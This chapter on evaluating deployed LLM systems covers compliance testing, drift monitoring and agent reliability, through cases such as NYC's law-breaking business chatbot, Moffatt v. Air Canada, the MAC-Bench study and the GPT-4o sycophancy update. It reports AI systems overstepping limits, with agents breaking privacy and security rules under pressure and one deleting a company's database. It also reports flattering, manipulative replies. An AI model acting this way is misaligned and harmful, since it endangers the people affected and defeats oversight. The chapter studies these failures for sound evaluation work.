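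Experts are not a good substitute for patients, even for judging how clearly a chatbot writes. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), two doctors and two people without medical training rated the conversations of two triage tools. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.13 for one tool and −0.12 for the other. A readability formula was no better a guide, since it gave a better score to the tool that both groups found less clear. With only two raters in each group, some of the disagreement may reflect individual taste.

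When the users are professionals, a test can measure outcomes for the people they serve. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in Kenya in which 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients, with or without an LLM's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77, which favoured the LLM, but the 95% range of 0.55 to 1.08 included 1, the value for no effect. When failures are this rare, even a trial with thousands of patients can miss a modest benefit.

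## Compliance and New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners follow its rules. The city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages, including advice on avoiding violations and fines. Five months later, reporters at The Markup, which investigates technology, asked the chatbot questions a landlord or employer might ask. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a repost of the March 2024 investigation, describes what they and a housing expert found.

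| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, since 2020 |
| Can an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Can a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No |

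The chatbot gave different answers to the same question. One reporter once got the correct answer, that landlords must accept vouchers, but ten other staff members asked the same question and all got the wrong answer. Quartz asked a similar question and got the right answer. A city employee who tried each question once could therefore have missed the problem. The chatbot's page told users to check answers against the links provided, but many answers had no links.

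These tests do not establish the chatbot's error rate, because the reporters did not choose their questions at random from those users ask. A city spokesperson said the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers, but that does not establish the rate either.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), the city relabelled it "a beta product" and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*).

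The city later improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Shortly before the investigation appeared, the city's commissioner for small business services mentioned a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, and said, "That can't happen to government."

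The customer was Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date. But the reply linked to a page with a rule against applying after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the reduced fare.

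In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

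The decision's legal weight is limited. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal did not specify what testing would have amounted to reasonable care or consider whether a prominent disclaimer like New York's would have protected the airline. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used an LLM.

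### Two meanings of compliance

In one sense, a system complies if its outputs and actions obey the rules, and a tester checks this by running it. In another, an organization complies if it can show that it met its duties, such as testing before release and monitoring afterwards. An auditor checks this mainly by examining records.

Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's own policy, and the airline did not give the tribunal a copy of the contract terms it was relying on.

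A careful developer may have a lawful chatbot but no records to prove it. Another may have complete records of a test that left out the questions its chatbot gets wrong.

### Turning a legal rule into tests

New York's voucher rule is a good example of how to test for the first kind of compliance. The tester first writes the rule in plain terms: a landlord may not reject a tenant for using a voucher or other rental assistance to help pay the rent, except in certain small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. A lawyer adds the legal source, the exact limits of the exception and the date of the check.

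The tester then collects questions that involve the rule. Some should ask about it directly and others indirectly, as users often do. The set also needs questions about the exception and about lawful conduct that resembles a violation. The cases below are invented.

| User's message | Allowed response | Forbidden response |
|---|---|---|
| Must I take tenants on rental assistance? | Yes, except in some small buildings | No |
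| Write an advert for my flat that says "no vouchers" | An explanation of the rule, or an advert without those words | An advert with those words |
| I live in the building. Can I refuse vouchers? | A question about the building, or an explanation of the exception | Yes, with no conditions |
| Someone has already signed the lease. Can I turn down a later applicant who has a voucher? | Yes, because the flat is taken | None, but refusing to answer is unhelpful |

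A fixed rule in code can find the words "no vouchers" in an advert, but a lawyer or an LLM judge has to assess most of these responses. The LLM judge should get a narrow question, such as whether the response states or implies that an unlawful refusal is allowed. Lawyers should check its verdicts on a sample that includes planted forbidden responses, because real ones may be too rare to show how often the judge misses them.

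Before testing, the deployer sets a pass mark, the score the system must meet for release. For forbidden responses, the pass mark can be zero and can serve as a hard gate, so that good scores elsewhere can't offset a failure. The deployer also needs a pass mark for helpfulness, perhaps 90% allowed responses, because otherwise a chatbot that declines every question would pass. New York's apparent limits on questions could have reduced the number of unlawful answers while making the chatbot less useful.

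Each question needs several runs. If the chatbot gives a forbidden response to a question in a share *f* of runs, the probability of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *f*)^*n*. When *f* is 10%, that probability is 35% for ten runs and first drops below 5% at 29 runs.

Twenty questions with 15 runs each produce 300 responses. If none is forbidden, the tester can be 95% confident that the average rate of forbidden responses to those questions is below about 1%. Even at 1%, 1,000 landlords who each asked one such question would get about ten forbidden responses. The 1% limit applies only to the questions tested, so the set should include questions from real users. It should also cover every language the chatbot supports, because The Markup found similar errors in other languages.

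Nobody can write such cases for every rule on 2,000 web pages. A deployer can start with the rules that would do the most harm if broken, and have the chatbot send questions about untested rules to a person or an official page. The same method works for an organization's internal rules, such as those a bank like Standard Chartered might set for an email generator.

### Agents that complete the task but break the rules

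An agent can break a rule in a step that its final output does not reveal. A report on a department's salaries may look the same whether the agent read only the figures it needed or exported the whole staff database. The tester therefore has to check the record of the agent's actions.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, built a benchmark called MAC-Bench to do this. It has four stages:

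1. An LLM agent turns laws and security standards into rules that a program or judge can check. There are 847, from sources that include European and Chinese privacy law.
2. A second agent writes tasks in which following the rules makes success harder. It adds pressure, such as an order from the chief executive or a tight deadline.
3. A third agent builds a simulated workplace with databases, files and a log of every action.
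4. An auditor, which is either a program or an LLM judge, compares the action record with the rules.

The researchers produced 4,128 scenarios and tested 12 models under combined pressure from authority and urgency. The models ran in AutoGen, a framework that lets a coordinating agent pass parts of a task to other agents. The agents' system prompts included instructions to follow privacy and security rules.

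| Model | Tasks completed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 97.1% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.9% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3 | 91.4% | 52.1% |

For each run, the auditor calculates the share of applicable rules that the agents broke, with serious rules counting for more. The compliance rate is 1 minus the average of these shares. GPT-5's 35.2% therefore means that its agents broke about 65% of the rules, weighted by severity, in an average run, not that 35.2% of the runs were lawful.

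Without pressure, GPT-5's compliance rate was 99.1%. An appeal to authority alone cut it to 40.2%. The low figures were measured under pressure designed to cause violations, so they are a poor estimate of how often agents break rules in ordinary work. But managers do give urgent orders, so an agent that breaks rules when a task is urgent is not safe to deploy.

The framework made a large difference. With GPT-4o under the same pressure, AutoGen completed 96.8% of tasks at 38.5% compliance, while a single agent that alternated between reasoning and acting completed 88.5% at 72.1% compliance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when several agents share a task, none of them keeps track of the whole policy. This is plausible, though the frameworks also differed in other ways. Zhao and colleagues describe the violations as strategic, but a record of a skipped backup does not show whether the agent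 considered the rule or forgot it.

The researchers multiply the completion rate by the compliance rate, which gives GPT-5 a score of 34.6%. This score is not the share of tasks completed lawfully. Suppose agents complete two tasks and all the rules are equally serious. The score is 50% whether they break half the rules in each task or every rule in one task and none in the other, but only the second case includes a lawful run. A deployer learns more by counting the runs that complete the task without breaking any critical rule.

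The researchers also define a "Machiavellian Gap":

|(*C*₀ − *C*₁) − (*S*₀ − *S*₁)|,

where *C* is the compliance rate, *S* is the completion rate, and 0 and 1 mean without and with pressure. An agent whose compliance falls by 60 points while it still completes every task has a gap of 60. So does an agent that stays fully compliant by refusing 60% of the tasks, because the formula ignores the direction of the difference. The researchers' main ranking avoids this by subtracting compliance from completion.

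All of these scores count broken rules and give only a rough idea of harm. The harm depends on what the agent had access to. For example, one coding agent had access to a company's database and deleted it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The second kind of compliance matters most where a law imposes duties on an organization. New York's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools, is a narrow example, and the European Union's AI Act is a much broader one. The Act's main testing duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A chatbot that only explains business rules would probably not count as high-risk. Four of the Act's articles directly concern evaluation, and they apply mainly to the provider, usually the system's developer.

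- Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The provider chooses the metrics and thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. It does not set the share of errors that they must catch, which a deployer could measure with planted errors.
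- Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It gives no number, and leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data after release. It does not set how often to measure, or how large a decline calls for action.

As Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* explains, the Act ties its requirements to a system's intended purpose and the state of the art. A single accuracy figure for all high-risk systems would make little sense, because a system that ranks job applicants and one that helps dispatch ambulances make different errors with different consequences. The drawback of the Act's approach is that a provider can choose an easy metric and a low threshold.

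Technical standards should eventually supply some of the missing detail. Under the Act, a system that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

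The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, took effect on 27 July 2026. Articles 9, 14 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

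Article 72's status is less clear. The amendments did not postpone it, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such laws, lists the article's monitoring duties as applying to AI in many regulated products since 2 August 2026. But this monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that do not apply until 2027 or 2028. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. A provider can reasonably start collecting performance data now, because it will need a baseline to detect any later decline.

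### LLMs that judge compliance documents

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that assessing a system under the Act can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500. To find out whether LLMs could do some of this work, they had a model write 120 excerpts from technical documents about fictional high-risk systems. The excerpts covered eight uses, such as credit scoring and exam supervision, and each concerned one of five articles of the Act. The researchers steered two-thirds of the excerpts towards a violation.

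Three members of a six-person team of legal experts, which included law students and graduates, scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers call moderate. One excerpt about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one unusually strict and the other unusually lenient. Agreement rose to about 0.79 without them.

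Ten LLMs then scored the same excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120. This test is easy to pass, because 54% of the experts' individual scores were between 2 and 4, and a program that always answered 3 would have come within one point of those scores. Gemini still scored 0.863 out of 1 on a stricter measure, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large errors more heavily.

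Some models were much too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the experts' median and only 1.7% lower. When told to be harsh and critical, GPT-4o became less lenient, but its scores agreed less with the experts' on every other measure. Leniency is especially risky here because a false pass may let a non-compliant system reach the market, while an expert can correct a false alarm before release.

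The excerpts described systems that did not exist, so nobody could check them against real behaviour. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can judge whether a document describes compliance. A provider that reports 95% accuracy in its document would pass such a review even if the real figure were 70%.

### Paperwork and evidence

Critics see much of this work as a burden with little benefit. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly provided more time. Compliance work can also give organizations more reason to improve their documents than their systems. New York City changed its chatbot's disclaimer within days of the investigation, but the chatbot kept giving false answers.

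The usual argument for keeping records is that they make failures traceable. Moffatt's case would have been much harder to prove without the screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In MAC-Bench, only the action record could show that an agent had skipped a required step. New York's policy was to delete its chatbot's data within 30 days, except for questions used to improve it. This protected users' privacy but made it harder to find out how many landlords had received the wrong answer about vouchers. The city could have kept the questions and answers without the personal details.

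A useful record of compliance testing contains the rule being tested, the exact question, the full response, the grader's verdict, the date and the system version. Without these details, an auditor can't verify a statement such as "the chatbot underwent thorough legal testing". An auditor who has them can regrade a sample of the responses and put the same questions to the live chatbot. If the live answers are worse than the recorded ones, either the original test was unrepresentative or the system has changed since.

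## Drift in chatbots that changed after release

A deployer rarely controls everything that affects its system's answers. Another company usually runs the model, users bring new questions, and documents go out of date. Monitoring tools that record only errors and response times miss the resulting drift. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After the provider updates the model without notice, the assistant occasionally fails to follow that instruction. No error message appears, and the deployer may notice only weeks later, when satisfaction scores have fallen.

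Some papers, including Vinay's catalogue of failures, also use "drift" for an agent that departs from its instructions within a single run. This can happen on the agent's first day in service, so it needs a different test.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the study, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*), and many readers concluded that the model had lost much of its ability.

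But all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "composite" (not prime) would have scored zero. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The reply concluded that the model's usual answer had changed and that every version was equally bad at the task.

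Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. On this balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and the June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time. The March version did better here than in the reply's test, probably because the composites were easier. The reply had left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas about two-thirds of the composites in Chen's range are even or end in 5. If the March version still recognized 97.6% of the primes, it got about 70% of the composites right, roughly what checking only the last digit would achieve. The June version no longer made even that distinction. Although the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

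A programming test shows the difference between habit and ability more clearly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed the tests exactly as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. Without the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. The newer model was better at programming, but it would have broken any product that ran its output directly.

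An average can also hide changes that cancel out. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8% of the answers may therefore have gone from right to wrong, and up to 4% from wrong to right.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. Developers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update had passed review.

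The offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. An A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, also looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the company's researchers were already studying related problems. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

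The A/B test was a weak check for sycophancy because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating as a reward in training. A model trained to win approval will tend to get good ratings. OpenAI believes that the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so only a test of the combined update could have revealed the problem.

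OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It promised other changes, including an optional trial phase for volunteers and announcements of subtle updates. The company noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more harm in such conversations, so sycophancy had become riskier as the inputs changed.

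OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious case with a similar cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the word a few times asked for the investigation to include it. No drop in test scores had revealed the habit.

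A later increase in mentions of goblins led OpenAI to break down live traffic by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of the replies but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per reply as the other settings. Its training had rewarded metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to replies that didn't use that personality. A fixed test would not have counted these mentions until someone thought to include them, which is a good reason to read live replies.

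### Faults in the software that runs Claude

A model's answers can get worse while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces complaints about Claude in August and September 2025 to three faults in the infrastructure that serves it.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Worse answers to some Sonnet 4 users | 4 September |
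| An error in server settings | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| New code exposed a bug in a compiler, which translates programs for the chips | 25–26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most likely next word | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers then raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The fault affected some users more than others, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next ones sent there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

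Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had difficulty distinguishing their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests did not detect the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Rare faults are also hard to detect in average scores, since a fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower average accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users.

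In spring 2026 the trouble lay in the product around the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on complaints about Claude's performance on 14 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results, but users minded the loss more than it expected. It reversed the change on 7 April.
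- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The agent became forgetful and repetitive until the fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

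The API, through which other companies' software reaches the model, was unaffected. A test of the model alone would have found nothing wrong.

### Finding the source of a change

To find out why a score is falling, the tester changes one part of the system at a time and keeps the rest fixed.

| What may have changed | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The provider's model | Run the same test set on the old and new versions, with the same prompt and judge |
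| The serving software | Run one model version on different servers, hardware or hosting companies |
| The deployer's prompt or product | Undo one change at a time and rerun the test |
| Users' questions | Compare scores within each topic and count how common each topic is |
| Source documents | Have an expert update the reference answers, then run the test with the old documents and with corrected ones |
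| The LLM judge | Have the current judge regrade stored answers that people have already graded |

OpenAI took this approach when users complained about Codex, its coding agent, in autumn 2025. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team separately tested each type of hardware, successive software versions and two months of prompt changes. The team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made replies switch language affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more tools to the agent, which may have contributed to the problem. More sessions had also grown so long that the software had to summarize them, which lowered performance.

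A deployer that rents a model cannot inspect the provider's servers, but it can sometimes detect that something has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the next word or word fragment. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the team used a statistical test to compare their averages over time. For six of the providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year.

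At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of this kind cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions each time. Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a popular gateway, return the probabilities required for the check. The check also doesn't show whether a change came from a new model or new serving software, or whether the model got better or worse. It is best used as a signal to rerun the full test.

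A shift in users' questions can lower the score of a system that has not changed at all. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 95% of delivery questions and 70% of returns questions correctly. If 80% of the questions concern deliveries, overall accuracy is 90%. After the holidays only 60% do, and accuracy falls to 85%, although the chatbot is as good on each topic as before. One common measure of such a shift is the Population Stability Index, which *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes as standard in monitoring tools. For each topic, with *a* as its old share and *b* as its new one, the tester calculates

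(*b* − *a*) × ln(*b* / *a*)

and adds up the results. Here the index is about 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, values between 0.1 and 0.25 indicate a moderate shift.

When a chatbot's documents go out of date, its score on a fixed test set can stay the same even though its answers have become wrong. If a shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 and nobody updates the chatbot's documents or the reference answers, the chatbot will keep saying 60 and that answer will still pass the test. Each reference answer needs a date and a link to its source so someone can recheck it when the source changes.

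### When the judge changes

An LLM judge's results can change even when the dated version of the model stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate other agents. In May 2026, all eight runs showed the influence on the agents that the researchers were studying. In June, with the same procedure and dated version, none did. The researchers consider a silent model update the only plausible explanation, but a change in the serving software, like those at Anthropic, might also explain the difference.

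*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether the judge or the product has changed. Before monitoring begins, people grade a fixed set of answers. The current judge then regrades one of these at regular intervals while it grades live answers. A change in the product cannot affect the old answers, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones shifts, the judge has changed. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li used a stricter grading prompt, which lowered the product's apparent score, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs.

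This check uses a set of old answers, so it misses new kinds of cases. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can still lose agreement with human graders when users, policies or typical cases change. Experts therefore also need to grade a sample of recent answers from time to time.

### Monitoring step by step

A deployer can combine these checks in one routine:

1. Choose a dated model version, if the provider offers one, and record it together with the prompt, the document collection and the judge's version.
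2. Run the fixed test set several times before release to learn how much the results vary by themselves.
3. Rerun it on a schedule and before every planned change, through the same route that users' requests take.
4. Grade a fresh random sample of live conversations every week or month, and record the topic of each.
5. Set the alarms in advance, and decide who will investigate and who may restore the previous version.

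Pinning, or using a dated version of a model, prevents the provider from substituting a newer model under the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that the provider could point to updated versions. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. Pinning does not prevent faults in serving software, however, and providers eventually retire old versions. In 2023, OpenAI kept them for only a few months. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that deployers treat each new version like any other software update and automatically block it if it fails their own safety or performance tests.

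The repeated runs before release show how much answers normally vary, which is needed to interpret any later change. In Chen's study, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey differed between the March and June versions. Two runs of the same version differed on 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June.

Comparing runs question by question reveals more than comparing totals. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests whose type of outcome changes between versions, for example from answering to refusing, or from refusing to passing the user to staff. A change is not necessarily bad, but someone should read the cases where it happens. This measure misses answers that go from right to wrong, so the tester must also grade correctness.

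Some checks take little enough compute to run on every live reply. Code can record a reply's length, whether it is a refusal, whether it has the required format and whether it contains characters from an unexpected alphabet. A length check would have revealed the drop in GPT-4's replies from 638 characters to 4 within minutes. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters after the 2025 faults.

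Users' reports are also valuable, since users noticed several of these problems before the companies' tests detected them. OpenAI's Codex team linked each report to the exact hardware that handled the conversation. But a rise in complaints doesn't prove that a chatbot has got worse, because people also discover more of its limits as they use it more. Sceptics favoured this explanation for the complaints about GPT-4 in 2023.

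### How many answers to grade

Small samples miss all but the largest declines. Suppose accuracy falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) with a test at the 5% significance level, the number of graded answers needed before the change, and again after it, is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

| Fall in accuracy | Answers needed before and after |
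|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 200 each |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 each |
| 90% to 88% | about 3,800 each |
| 90% to 89% | about 14,700 each |

A team that grades only 200 answers before and 200 after has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%. An imperfect judge makes the fall harder to detect. With the judge described in the section on legal answers, which passes 95% of right answers and fails 80% of wrong ones, the measured pass rate would fall from 87.5% to 83.75%. Detecting that would take about 1,370 graded answers before and 1,370 after, twice as many as with perfect grading.

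A fixed test set needs fewer questions, because each question serves as its own comparison. Let *s* be the share of questions whose verdict changes in either direction and *d* the net fall. The number of questions is then about

[1.96√*s* + 0.84√(*s* − *d*²)]² / *d*².

If 7% of the answers go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, *s* is 0.09, *d* is 0.05, and about 280 questions are enough. The saving applies only to the fixed set, because live samples contain different questions each time and need the larger numbers.

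### False alarms

A deployer that watches many metrics will see some of them fall by chance. If it tests 20 unrelated metrics at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of metrics and so tests each one at the 0.25% level. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% then takes about 1,300 answers before and 1,300 after, instead of 680 each.

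Checking one metric repeatedly causes the same problem. Li simulated the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test on the latest results each time a new grade arrives. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative measures evidence of change by the money an imaginary gambler holds. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new grade that the system has changed. If it hasn't, the bets make no profit on average, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A team that sets its alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, however often it checks. To keep that limit across ten metrics, the threshold for each rises to $200.

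Watching fewer metrics is only a partial solution, because an average across topics can hide a problem in one of them. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in only one topic, while a monitor that tracked each topic separately did. A deployer can reserve automatic alarms for a few important metrics and topics, and confirm each alarm on a fresh sample before acting on it. If both tests use the 5% level, chance alone will produce an alarm and a confirmation only about once in 400 checks.

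Operators should correct serious individual failures without waiting for statistics. If a city's chatbot tells one landlord to refuse housing vouchers, the city should correct that answer the same day, regardless of the chatbot's average performance.

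## Robustness and consistency in customer-service agents

A system can complete a task one day and fail at it the next, even if nobody has changed it. An agent lacks consistency if it approves one passenger's refund and refuses another's in identical circumstances. Robustness is a separate property, which an agent lacks if it books the right flight from a clearly written request but the wrong one from a hurried text message.

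In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the robustness and consistency of agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Princeton-based team used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The team also used the airline tasks from τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which simulates customer service. In these tasks, agents handle bookings, cancellations and refunds.

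### How τ-bench grades an agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools for reading or changing the database, and a written policy on matters such as baggage and refunds. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

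When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with a reference version. The agent passes only if the two are identical and its messages include any required facts, such as the refund amount. The wording of the conversation and the order of the lookups do not affect the result.

This check is fast and repeatable, but it misses some failures. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can break the policy by issuing a return without the customer's confirmation and still pass. *Veritas* (2026) describes another gap in τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark. In 24 of its airline tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, as it should when the policy forbids what the customer wants. On these tasks, the grader cannot distinguish an agent that correctly refuses from one that does nothing.

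### Repeated success

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks an agent completes in one attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of *k* attempts, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

To estimate pass^k for a task from *n* runs with *c* successes, the tester calculates

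C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With four successes in five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain no failure, so pass^2 is 0.6. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. It suits a programmer who can test several versions of a program and keep one that works, but an airline cannot cancel a passenger's booking three times and keep the best result.

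Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how consistently they complete a task. Suppose agent A always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B has a 90% chance of completing any task. Pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, is 90% for A and 43% for B. The airline can find out which requests A gets wrong and send those to staff, but B could fail on any request.

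Real agents fall somewhere in between. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt and about 25% in all eight of eight attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 2%, so it must have completed some of them almost every time.

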